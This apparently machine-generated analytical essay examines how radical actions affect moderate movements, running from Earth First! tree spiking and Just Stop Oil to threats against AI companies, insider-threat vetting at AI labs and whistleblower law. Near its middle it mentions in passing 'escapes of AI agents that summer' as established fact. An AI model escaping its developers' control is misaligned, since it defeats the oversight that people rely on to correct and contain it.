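The public and the government can blame a whole movement for what a few of its members did, just as a manager might distrust every worried employee after one act of sabotage. American environmentalists have had long experience of this, because in the 1980s a small group of them openly recommended sabotage while much larger organisations worked lawfully to protect the same forests.

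Earth First!, a small group founded in 1980, accepted sabotage, which its members called "monkeywrenching", as a legitimate tactic because they thought they could not protect wilderness by working within the system, according to American University's *No Compromise in Defense of Mother Earth*. Dave Foreman, a co-founder, also hoped that a more extreme group would make the big conservation organisations look moderate. He was hoping for a form of what sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates.

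### Tree spiking and arson

Earth First!'s most notorious tactic was tree spiking, putting metal into trees to make them dangerous or expensive to saw. In May 1987 a saw at a mill in Cloverdale, California, hit a large nail in a redwood log and broke apart, badly injuring the face of George Alexander, a 23-year-old worker. Nobody established who had spiked the tree, and Earth First! denied responsibility, but the group had promoted the tactic for years and got much of the blame. In 1988 Congress made tree spiking on federal land a crime, in a drug law that also dealt with traps around marijuana plots.

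In April 1990 Earth First! activists in northern California renounced tree spiking. Judi Bari, their best-known organiser, wanted an alliance with loggers and mill workers, the people spiking was most likely to hurt. On 24 May a bomb exploded in Bari's car in Oakland, injuring her and a fellow activist, Darryl Cherney. Police arrested them within hours on suspicion of carrying the bomb. Prosecutors never charged them, and in 2002 a jury awarded them $4.4 million after finding that FBI agents and Oakland police had violated their rights. The renunciation, then only weeks old, seems to have done little to change how investigators saw the group.

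The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a loose network that grew out of Earth First!, went further and burned buildings. In October 1998 it set fires at the Vail ski resort in Colorado to protest an expansion into lynx habitat, causing about $12 million of damage. Vail opened the expansion in January 2000 anyway. In 2001 ELF members burned a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because they believed a scientist there was genetically engineering poplars. The fire also destroyed conservation research, including work on an endangered wildflower.

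In 2004 the FBI combined several investigations of such fires under the name Operation Backfire. Arrests began in December 2005, and in 2007 a federal judge in Oregon sentenced ten people to between about three and thirteen years in prison. In 2006 Congress had passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which increased the penalties for damaging businesses and laboratories that use animals or threatening people connected with them. The act was mainly a response to animal-rights campaigns, some of which had also used arson and threats. The sentences and the law were probably harsher partly because officials had become much readier to call a crime terrorism after the September 11 attacks.

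### The forests and the lawful groups

The saboteurs fared worse than the forests, which gained new protections in the 1990s. Conservation groups sued to protect the northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest, and in 1991 a federal judge blocked most timber sales in its habitat. The government adopted a new plan for the region in 1994, and by the end of the decade, logging in the federal forests the plan covered had fallen by more than 80% from its late-1980s level. In 1999, after years of lawsuits and mass protests, the federal and California governments bought the Headwaters Forest, a large stand of old redwoods.

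Lawsuits and the Endangered Species Act deserve most of the credit for protecting the forests. Earth First! helped publicise the forests, but much of that publicity came from blockades and demonstrations. Nobody has shown that tree spiking protected a large area.

The lawful groups did not suffer a general collapse in support either. The Sierra Club's membership more than tripled in the 1980s, when tree spiking was at its height. Anger at the Reagan administration's environmental policies is a more likely cause of that growth than Foreman's plan to make the club look moderate.

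The government distinguished between groups less carefully than the public did. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the FBI for investigating people connected with Greenpeace and the animal-rights group PETA on weak grounds. The bureau had classified some investigations of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism cases. In 2009 prosecutors used the 2006 act against four protesters in California whose alleged conduct included chanting and writing in chalk outside researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the charges the next year because the indictment did not specify their alleged crime. By then the four had been under prosecution for more than a year, even though the act contained an exception for lawful protest.

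### What the experiments found

Researchers can measure on a small scale how radical acts affect support for a moderate group by randomly assigning people to read about either a radical act or a mild one. The historical record doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can observe how much support the Sierra Club would have had if Earth First! had not existed.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments of this kind, three of them preregistered. The movements included animal-rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion campaigners, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property. Participants consistently gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause, and their prior political views made little difference. The dilemma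 is that the tactics that attract attention also reduce support. Kovacheff thought activists should at least know about this trade-off, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

Two of the same researchers then asked how a radical group affects support for a more moderate group in the same movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) recruited 1,116 Americans online for an experiment on animal rights and 1,656 for one on climate change. Each participant first read about one group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied independently. In the climate experiment, the group with radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

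In both experiments, the radical group's tactics raised support for the moderate group. Average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal-rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderates higher than one who had not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference. In the animal-rights experiment, support for the radicals themselves fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderates gained.

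Contrast best fits the data as an explanation. A group that lobbies and holds peaceful demonstrations looks less extreme next to people throwing stones, so readers identify with it more. Radical aims had almost no effect on support for the moderates. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for animal welfare or climate policies in general.

One later experiment, with 8,001 participants in France, compared a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that more extreme actions caused larger drops in support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. They did not increase support for a moderate group. The sample was probably large enough to detect an increase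 of the size found in America, so chance does not explain the difference very well.

By contrast, two smaller studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found that extreme protests turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement or climate action (Anthropocene Magazine, *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025).

People's own accounts of how protests affect them are more negative. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* reports that 46% of Americans surveyed said disruptive, nonviolent protests lowered their support for efforts against climate change, and only 13% said the protests raised it. Among Republicans, 69% said their support fell. But someone who never supported climate policy can also give that answer to express dislike of the protesters, so experiments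 are better evidence here.

### Just Stop Oil

A British campaign offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Just Stop Oil, a small group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, blockaded the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) describes a YouGov survey of 1,741 people on 4 November, 1,415 of whom answered again between 14 and 21 November. Ostarek and colleagues reported in 2024 that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, had risen from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) converts this increase to about two million people. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the result.

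The survey followed the same people through a real event, but it had no comparison group that missed the news. The United Nations climate conference in Egypt took place during the same fortnight and could also have increased support for environmental groups. The researchers found that support for Friends of the Earth rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which is some evidence that the blockade contributed. But people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both the blockade and the conference.

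Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, looked at the whole three-year campaign and called the flank effect found in real events very small. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, but public concern about climate change stayed about the same. Support for a ban on new licences fell in the summer of 2023 and had recovered by February 2025. The fall was mostly among Conservative voters, who were probably responding to their own government's arguments about energy security.

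Just Stop Oil got a lot of attention but was poor at using it to communicate its demand. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of respondents had heard of the group, but only 17 people out of 250 could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Newspapers wrote mainly about the disruption, and the share of articles quoting the activists fell by about half between April 2022 and June 2023. However, after a surge in coverage of the protests, the number of press articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August. Berglund and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence, though the two main parties were also arguing about licences that summer.

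The legal backlash against Just Stop Oil was more severe than the shift in public opinion. In July 2024 a court sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison. When Berglund and colleagues asked about nonviolent but disruptive protest in general, only 29% of respondents favoured prison, but a separate poll that named Just Stop Oil found majority support for its members' sentences. Politicians used the group to justify stricter protest laws, although many voters had wanted such laws before it existed. Politicians can thus use a disliked group to justify rules that later apply to everyone.

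### When moderates gain and when they lose

Some of the disagreement between these studies disappears when the effects on radicals, moderates and the cause are considered separately. Radicals nearly always lose support. It is less certain whether moderates gain any. The effect on the cause is the most disputed, since the French experiment and most of Feinberg's found a loss of support and the others found none.

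How radical acts affect support for moderates seems to depend largely on whether people can tell the two groups apart. Simpson and colleagues made this easy by describing two named groups one after the other. They warned that if more time had passed, readers might have remembered only that environmentalists throw stones, and judged the moderates by that. They also expected moderates to do worse when opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same. Grant Shapps, the British energy secretary, tried something similar in 2023 when he called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

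*They're going too far*, which reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, found that a radical group raised support for a moderate one only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. Bari tried to create that distance by renouncing tree spiking, but the Oakland arrests suggest that one announcement may not be enough for an audience that has already made up its mind, especially when the moderates and the radicals share a name.

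### Threats and attacks on AI companies

AI companies have faced a few violent threats and attacks from outside. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after police received a call about a man threatening to harm people near its offices. An internal message linked him to the protest group Stop AI, according to a WIRED report copied in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. He had co-founded the group and had allegedly assaulted one of its leaders after suggesting that it give up nonviolence. Nobody at OpenAI was hurt. He was still missing the following April, Goldman reported, and Stop AI said it had removed him in 2025.

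The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home took place on 10 April 2026. The suspect then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police found a document with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days of the attack, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. Those two reportedly had no connection with the firebombing suspect, and it would be wrong to count the shooting as an attack by opponents of AI without evidence of a motive.

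In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel, to find out whether he had help (Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His state of mind bears on whether the attack can be treated as a product of the movement's ideas.

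Safety groups distanced themselves from the attack, as the Austrian experiment suggests they should. PauseAI condemned it, and Stop AI said the suspect had once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would. Before any attack, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, had already parted ways with its new head of public engagement a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

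Critics blamed the movement's ideas as much as its members. After the November threat, Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* called for a closer look at how fear of AI turns into threats against the people who build it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic claims can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Transformer added that decades of climate warnings had not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect from Weiss-Blatt's argument.

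The attack also took time from lawful campaigning. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and when she landed she faced questions about a man she did not know. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company was building a way to monitor activism against AI. Anthropic has good reason to want warning of an attack, but a system that follows activists will mostly collect information about people doing nothing illegal.

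Transformer found social media users joking about the firebombing and offering to pay the suspect's bail, while people who worked on AI safety condemned it. The jokes reveal little about what most people thought. An NBC News poll from around that time is a better guide to the general mood. It found that voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Neither source shows whether the attack changed anyone's opinion of AI safety groups, which would require asking the same questions before and after it.

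The firebombing did no obvious lasting damage to the movement. The Pacing the Frontier petition came only three months later, and in September politicians of both parties responded to Jacob Coxon's warning. However, the escapes of AI agents that summer could easily have hidden a moderate loss of trust, and some of Coxon's critics were already inclined to see the movement as a conspiracy.

### When the actor is a trusted employee

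None of these experiments compared an outsider's act with the same act by a trusted employee. The employee's colleagues would find it harder to distance themselves from the act. PauseAI could point out that the suspect had never held a role in the organization, but a safety team could not say that of a colleague who had attended its meetings and used its access. Its members would also struggle to prove that they had not known about the act beforehand.

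A leaker might still keep more public sympathy than someone who throws a firebomb. Feinberg and colleagues tied the loss of support to acts that people see as harmful or highly disruptive, and many readers may see publishing evidence of a danger as neither. The public can also learn what worries a leaker from the leaked documents, as it could from Frances Haugen's, whereas most people who had heard of Just Stop Oil did not know what it wanted. Sabotage, however, damages something without informing anyone, and the company would usually be the first to describe what happened.

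A movement also loses people when they are imprisoned or fired. Gunderson and Charles, who argue against property destruction by climate activists, point out that only the most committed would take part and that they can contribute little from prison. The loss would be greater in AI safety, where few people have both the technical skill and the access to study unreleased models.

The audience is different too. Surveys measure the average opinion of people who have no power over the moderates, while safety staff depend on a few executives and security officers, who decide what those staff may see. A contrast effect is still possible inside a company. An executive who has just dealt with a saboteur may find an employee who only argues in meetings much easier to work with, and may open a better channel for complaints to prevent another incident.

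But decisions about access depend more on the worst that any one team member might do. Suppose a security officer believes that one safety researcher in a hundred would damage a training run. A team of fifty then has about a 40% chance of including at least one such person, by the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse. The officer may restrict all fifty, even while liking and respecting the other forty-nine more than before.

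## Vetting, monitoring and hiring at AI companies

The leading AI companies already vet their employees, limit what they can see, and monitor for misuse of access. They say they do this to keep out spies and thieves. After a leak or an act of sabotage by someone who feared AI, they could use the same measures to restrict safety staff, including whole teams, and the law would only partly prevent it.

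### Controls already in place

In 2023 the leading developers promised the White House that they would set up a "robust insider threat detection program" and give access to model weights only to people who needed it for their work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) grades the companies on both promises. These programmes therefore predate the disputes of 2026.

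Ma reports that OpenAI hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and that the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the company develops its most advanced AI.

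Job advertisements have also become more demanding. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience in early 2024. By November 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a government security clearance, who would run months-long inquiries using access records, digital forensics and interviews. Huxiu also reports that security officers recommend checking people's finances and social ties and giving them lie-detector tests. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from requiring such tests, with some exceptions.

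Huxiu explains the hiring by citing both the hidden recorder at OpenAI and the dismissal of the three safety researchers. Readers could easily conclude that the researchers posed the same kind of threat as the engineer charged over the recorder.

Controls meant to stop spies already make ordinary work harder. OpenAI lets only approved people discuss certain projects, which has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Companies sometimes decide that a control is too burdensome. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay critical of Anthropic, claims that the company quietly dropped a commitment to strong protection against insiders for some of its more capable models.

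### How security studies rank ideological insiders

The best-known study of security at AI companies, by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), is about the theft of model weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. In a newsletter, RAND listed steps that companies could take immediately, including giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up insider-threat programmes.

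A sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which are harder to guard because employees carry them in their heads. It describes five levels of protection. The third level, which the paper says companies could probably start on now, includes insider-threat programmes. The top two call for vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The framework describes what each level would require and leaves companies to decide whether it is worthwhile.

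Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat well-meaning employees as a major risk, because people give away secrets in casual conversations and conference talks. That concern is reasonable, but limits on communication would especially hinder safety staff, since much of their work involves outsiders.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, comes closest to ranking ideological insiders against other attackers. It ranks foreign governments as the most likely attackers and rates insiders "moderately likely", the same as terrorist organisations, though insiders would have a better chance of success because they already have access. Its insider category includes people recruited by foreign intelligence services, people with personal grievances and people driven by ideology. The report gives no separate estimate for ideologues, or for those who want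 to slow AI down because they think it is dangerous.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies strengthen their insider-threat programmes, require several people to approve important changes, keep records that nobody can alter and divide sensitive work between teams. They acknowledge that dividing the work lowers productivity and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole process. They are unusually worried about executives, who can often override security controls and might secretly make a powerful model loyal to themselves. Requiring two people to approve a change restrains a chief executive as well as a junior researcher, without anyone having to judge their beliefs about AI.

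Delaney and colleagues list grievances, espionage and "misguided ideological motivations" among the reasons an insider might go rogue. None of these studies identifies fear of AI as a warning sign, but each has a category broad enough to include it.

### Proposals for clearances and graded vetting

Several proposals would bring AI companies closer to the government's system of security clearances. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, considers ordinary commercial background checks too weak to stop spies, some of whom have used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs. It suggests clearances or "clearance-like" checks, which could also let companies see classified warnings about threats.

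In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, including staff vetting, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. A week later the Commerce Department began requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees' access to them until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

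Just Security's article argues for graded vetting instead of excluding foreigners. Most employees would need only a basic check. People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would face closer questions about their foreign contacts. The strictest vetting would apply to the few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards. For them, companies could use the government's clearance criteria, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and continue the checks after hiring.

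These criteria are about foreign ties and money, and a worried researcher could pass them all. But safety staff would face more vetting than most colleagues, because testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities is a large part of their work. Under the government's clearance guidelines, reviewers also consider how someone has handled protected information, including a company's private information. A researcher dismissed over an accusation like OpenAI's might struggle to get approval at the next company, even if the accusation was false.

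California law gives job applicants some protection against secret vetting. An employer that hires an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on an applicant must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. Just Security's article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and send companies only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for certain jobs. Limiting disclosure makes sense for catching a spy, but a safety researcher whom an investigator had misjudged would lose the best chance to find and correct the mistake.

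### Evidence of bias in hiring

There is very little direct evidence that AI companies reject applicants for worrying about AI. No leading company is known to have such a policy, no executive at one has publicly endorsed the idea, and nobody seems to have surveyed rejected applicants. The closest evidence is an essay about Jacob Coxon in which Ben Goertzel, who does not run one of the leading companies, says he would avoid hiring a "doomer".

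In public, OpenAI and Anthropic still appear to accept staff who worry about AI risk. OpenAI employed hundreds of people who signed the petition for a slower pace, and Anthropic has let its head of alignment say publicly that AI could kill everyone. Both still recruit for safety work. Transformer noted that Meta's October 2025 layoffs reportedly fell heavily on staff who reviewed projects for safety and privacy risks, but they were part of a much larger round of cuts, and nobody has linked them to a leak.

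The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely tell applicants why they were rejected. Experiments with invented applicants are a better test. In one, Karen Gift and Thomas Gift sent about 1,200 résumés to employers in two American counties, one liberal and one conservative. Applicants who appeared to support the locally unpopular party got fewer calls than those who revealed no politics. A lawful opinion can therefore put employers off even when it has no bearing on the job. Nobody has published a similar experiment on AI companies, where a past job at a safety nonprofit could have the same effect. Such an experiment would be hard to run because these companies fill many research posts through personal contacts.

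### How a few leakers make many people suspects

Suspicion would spread even if a company tried to be fair. Suppose a company has 400 safety staff, two of whom would leak, and it screens them all with a method that catches 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the screen would flag 1.6 leakers and about 20 people who would never leak.

Now suppose a leak at a competitor frightens the company into using a stricter screen, which catches 95% of leakers but wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. It flags about 62 people, which puts 40 more employees under suspicion, and the company can expect to catch only 0.3 more leakers.

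Screening safety staff would also miss most leakers. Suppose the company has 400 safety staff, two of whom would leak, and 5,000 other employees, five of whom would leak. Safety staff are then five times as likely to leak as their colleagues, but five of the seven leakers work outside the safety teams.

A security officer might still choose the stricter screen. Executives will blame the officer for a leak, but they are unlikely to notice a safety study that never happened because a researcher lost access. The stricter screen may even make sense for the company, since one leak of a valuable secret could hurt it far more than frustrating 60 employees would. But much of the harm from the missing study falls on the public, which has no part in the decision.

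How much screening harms the employees it flags depends heavily on what the company does next. If an investigator clears them within a week, they lose little. They lose much more if managers simply stop inviting them to meetings, because then nobody tells them they are under suspicion or gives them a chance to answer. If the screen relies on signals such as petitions signed and past employers, most of the people it flags will have these in common. Colleagues may then treat signing a petition as a warning, much as American officials once treated physicists' lawful politics as a sign of disloyalty.

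### What a company would lose by excluding worried people

People who worry about AI disagree about how much would be lost if companies stopped hiring them. One side says companies would lose the people most likely to notice danger. At OpenAI, these included the two employees who warned about monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face, and others whose long-standing complaints about security appear in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Not all of these employees worked on safety, but they raised the kind of concerns that companies need worried people to raise.

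If AI companies excluded applicants who are worried about AI's dangers, they would still fill their safety jobs. The new staff might be just as skilled but less inclined to see a strange test result as a reason to stop. They would also have less influence on the colleagues who build the models, who probably take a danger more seriously when someone they see every day is afraid of it.

Others argue that safety staff at these companies mainly lend them credibility. A company with a respected safety team can recruit idealistic engineers, reassure politicians and argue that it needs no strict rules, while its executives build models as fast as before. OpenAI's executives received the warning about monitoring and continued the tests. On this view, excluding worried people would do little harm and might help, because the public could see more clearly what the companies were doing. It might also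 slow the companies a little, since some worried people, including Coxon, work on making models more capable.

A warning that executives ignore can still be useful later. The emails about monitoring became public and gave outsiders a reason to doubt OpenAI's safeguards. Employees can also report a danger to a regulator, unlike people the company never hired. The critics reply that very few employees do this, and that those who keep waiting for a better moment help the company in the meantime.

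The disagreement is mainly about whether safety staff ever change what a company does, and the answer probably varies between companies. Staff who can delay a model's release are worth far more than staff who only write reports. The credibility argument is most convincing for a company that routinely overrules its safety team, but such a company may also have the strongest motive to get rid of the people who object. Excluding them would then remove the last people who could report problems at the company where such reports matter most, so the loss seems larger than the critics acknowledge, even if most warnings have no effect.

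### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government treated an AI company's safety commitments as a security problem. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The laws on such designations are meant to guard against sabotage or manipulation of products the government buys.

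In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, published that month. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

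The dispute arose because the government objected to conditions that Anthropic's leaders had stated openly, not because of a leak, sabotage or any other act by an insider. The Pentagon also had an understandable worry that a supplier might change its product in the middle of an operation. But almost any AI company can alter its models, and the Pentagon singled out one that had refused to drop its limits.

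The government's argument in this case could easily extend from companies to people. If a supplier that might refuse a use of its models is a security risk, an official could say the same of an employee who might refuse to work on that use. Sabotage by a safety-motivated insider at Anthropic would make that argument much stronger, because the government could then point to real interference with a model. Under the June memorandum, the Pentagon must also help AI companies vet their staff, as must other bodies. There is no evidence that the Pentagon has asked about anyone's views on AI safety.

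The California ruling shows that courts can stop the government from punishing a company for what it says. It would not help a researcher punished by an employer, because the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies.

### Legal limits on retaliation

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of these models from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

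SB 53 has several large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it protects many safety staff but probably would not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The danger they report must be specific and substantial and involve a possible catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Transformer noted that an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could report. SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or, in most cases, to an outside evaluator such as METR. An older state law covers employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

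European protection goes further in some ways. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, its main law on AI. The European Commission opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. The directive can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act on a report, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. It also counts industry-wide blacklisting as retaliation. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and it is unclear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

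The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of the gaps in American whistleblower protections. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these rights. The bill has not become law, and Transformer wrote in late 2025 that new federal protections were unlikely soon. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told the publication that legal categories like public health might not cover less familiar dangers, such as extremely persuasive AI systems.

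Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so its employees can now also use an existing financial law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But like Frances Haugen, they would have to present a danger to the public as a deception of investors.

Company policies can cover concerns that the law does not, but the company writes them and usually judges whether it has followed them. When Transformer examined OpenAI's policy in late 2025, reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the person reporting. OpenAI has since expanded the policy. Anthropic was about to publish its own at the time, while Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer questions about theirs. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wants companies to publish figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them, which OpenAI had not agreed to do. Another AI company,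 which Koch did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign for openness with a cease-and-desist letter from its lawyers.

Job applicants have the least protection. SB 53 covers people who already work for a developer, and neither it nor the federal bill was designed to protect applicants rejected for signing a petition. California also forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, which might cover signing the petition, but an applicant would first have to prove that the signature was the reason for the rejection. British law may be more helpful to people who apply to Google DeepMind in London. A British tribunal held in 2009 that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify for the same protection against discrimination as a religion. A sincere belief that AI endangers humanity might qualify too, though no court is known to have decided that.
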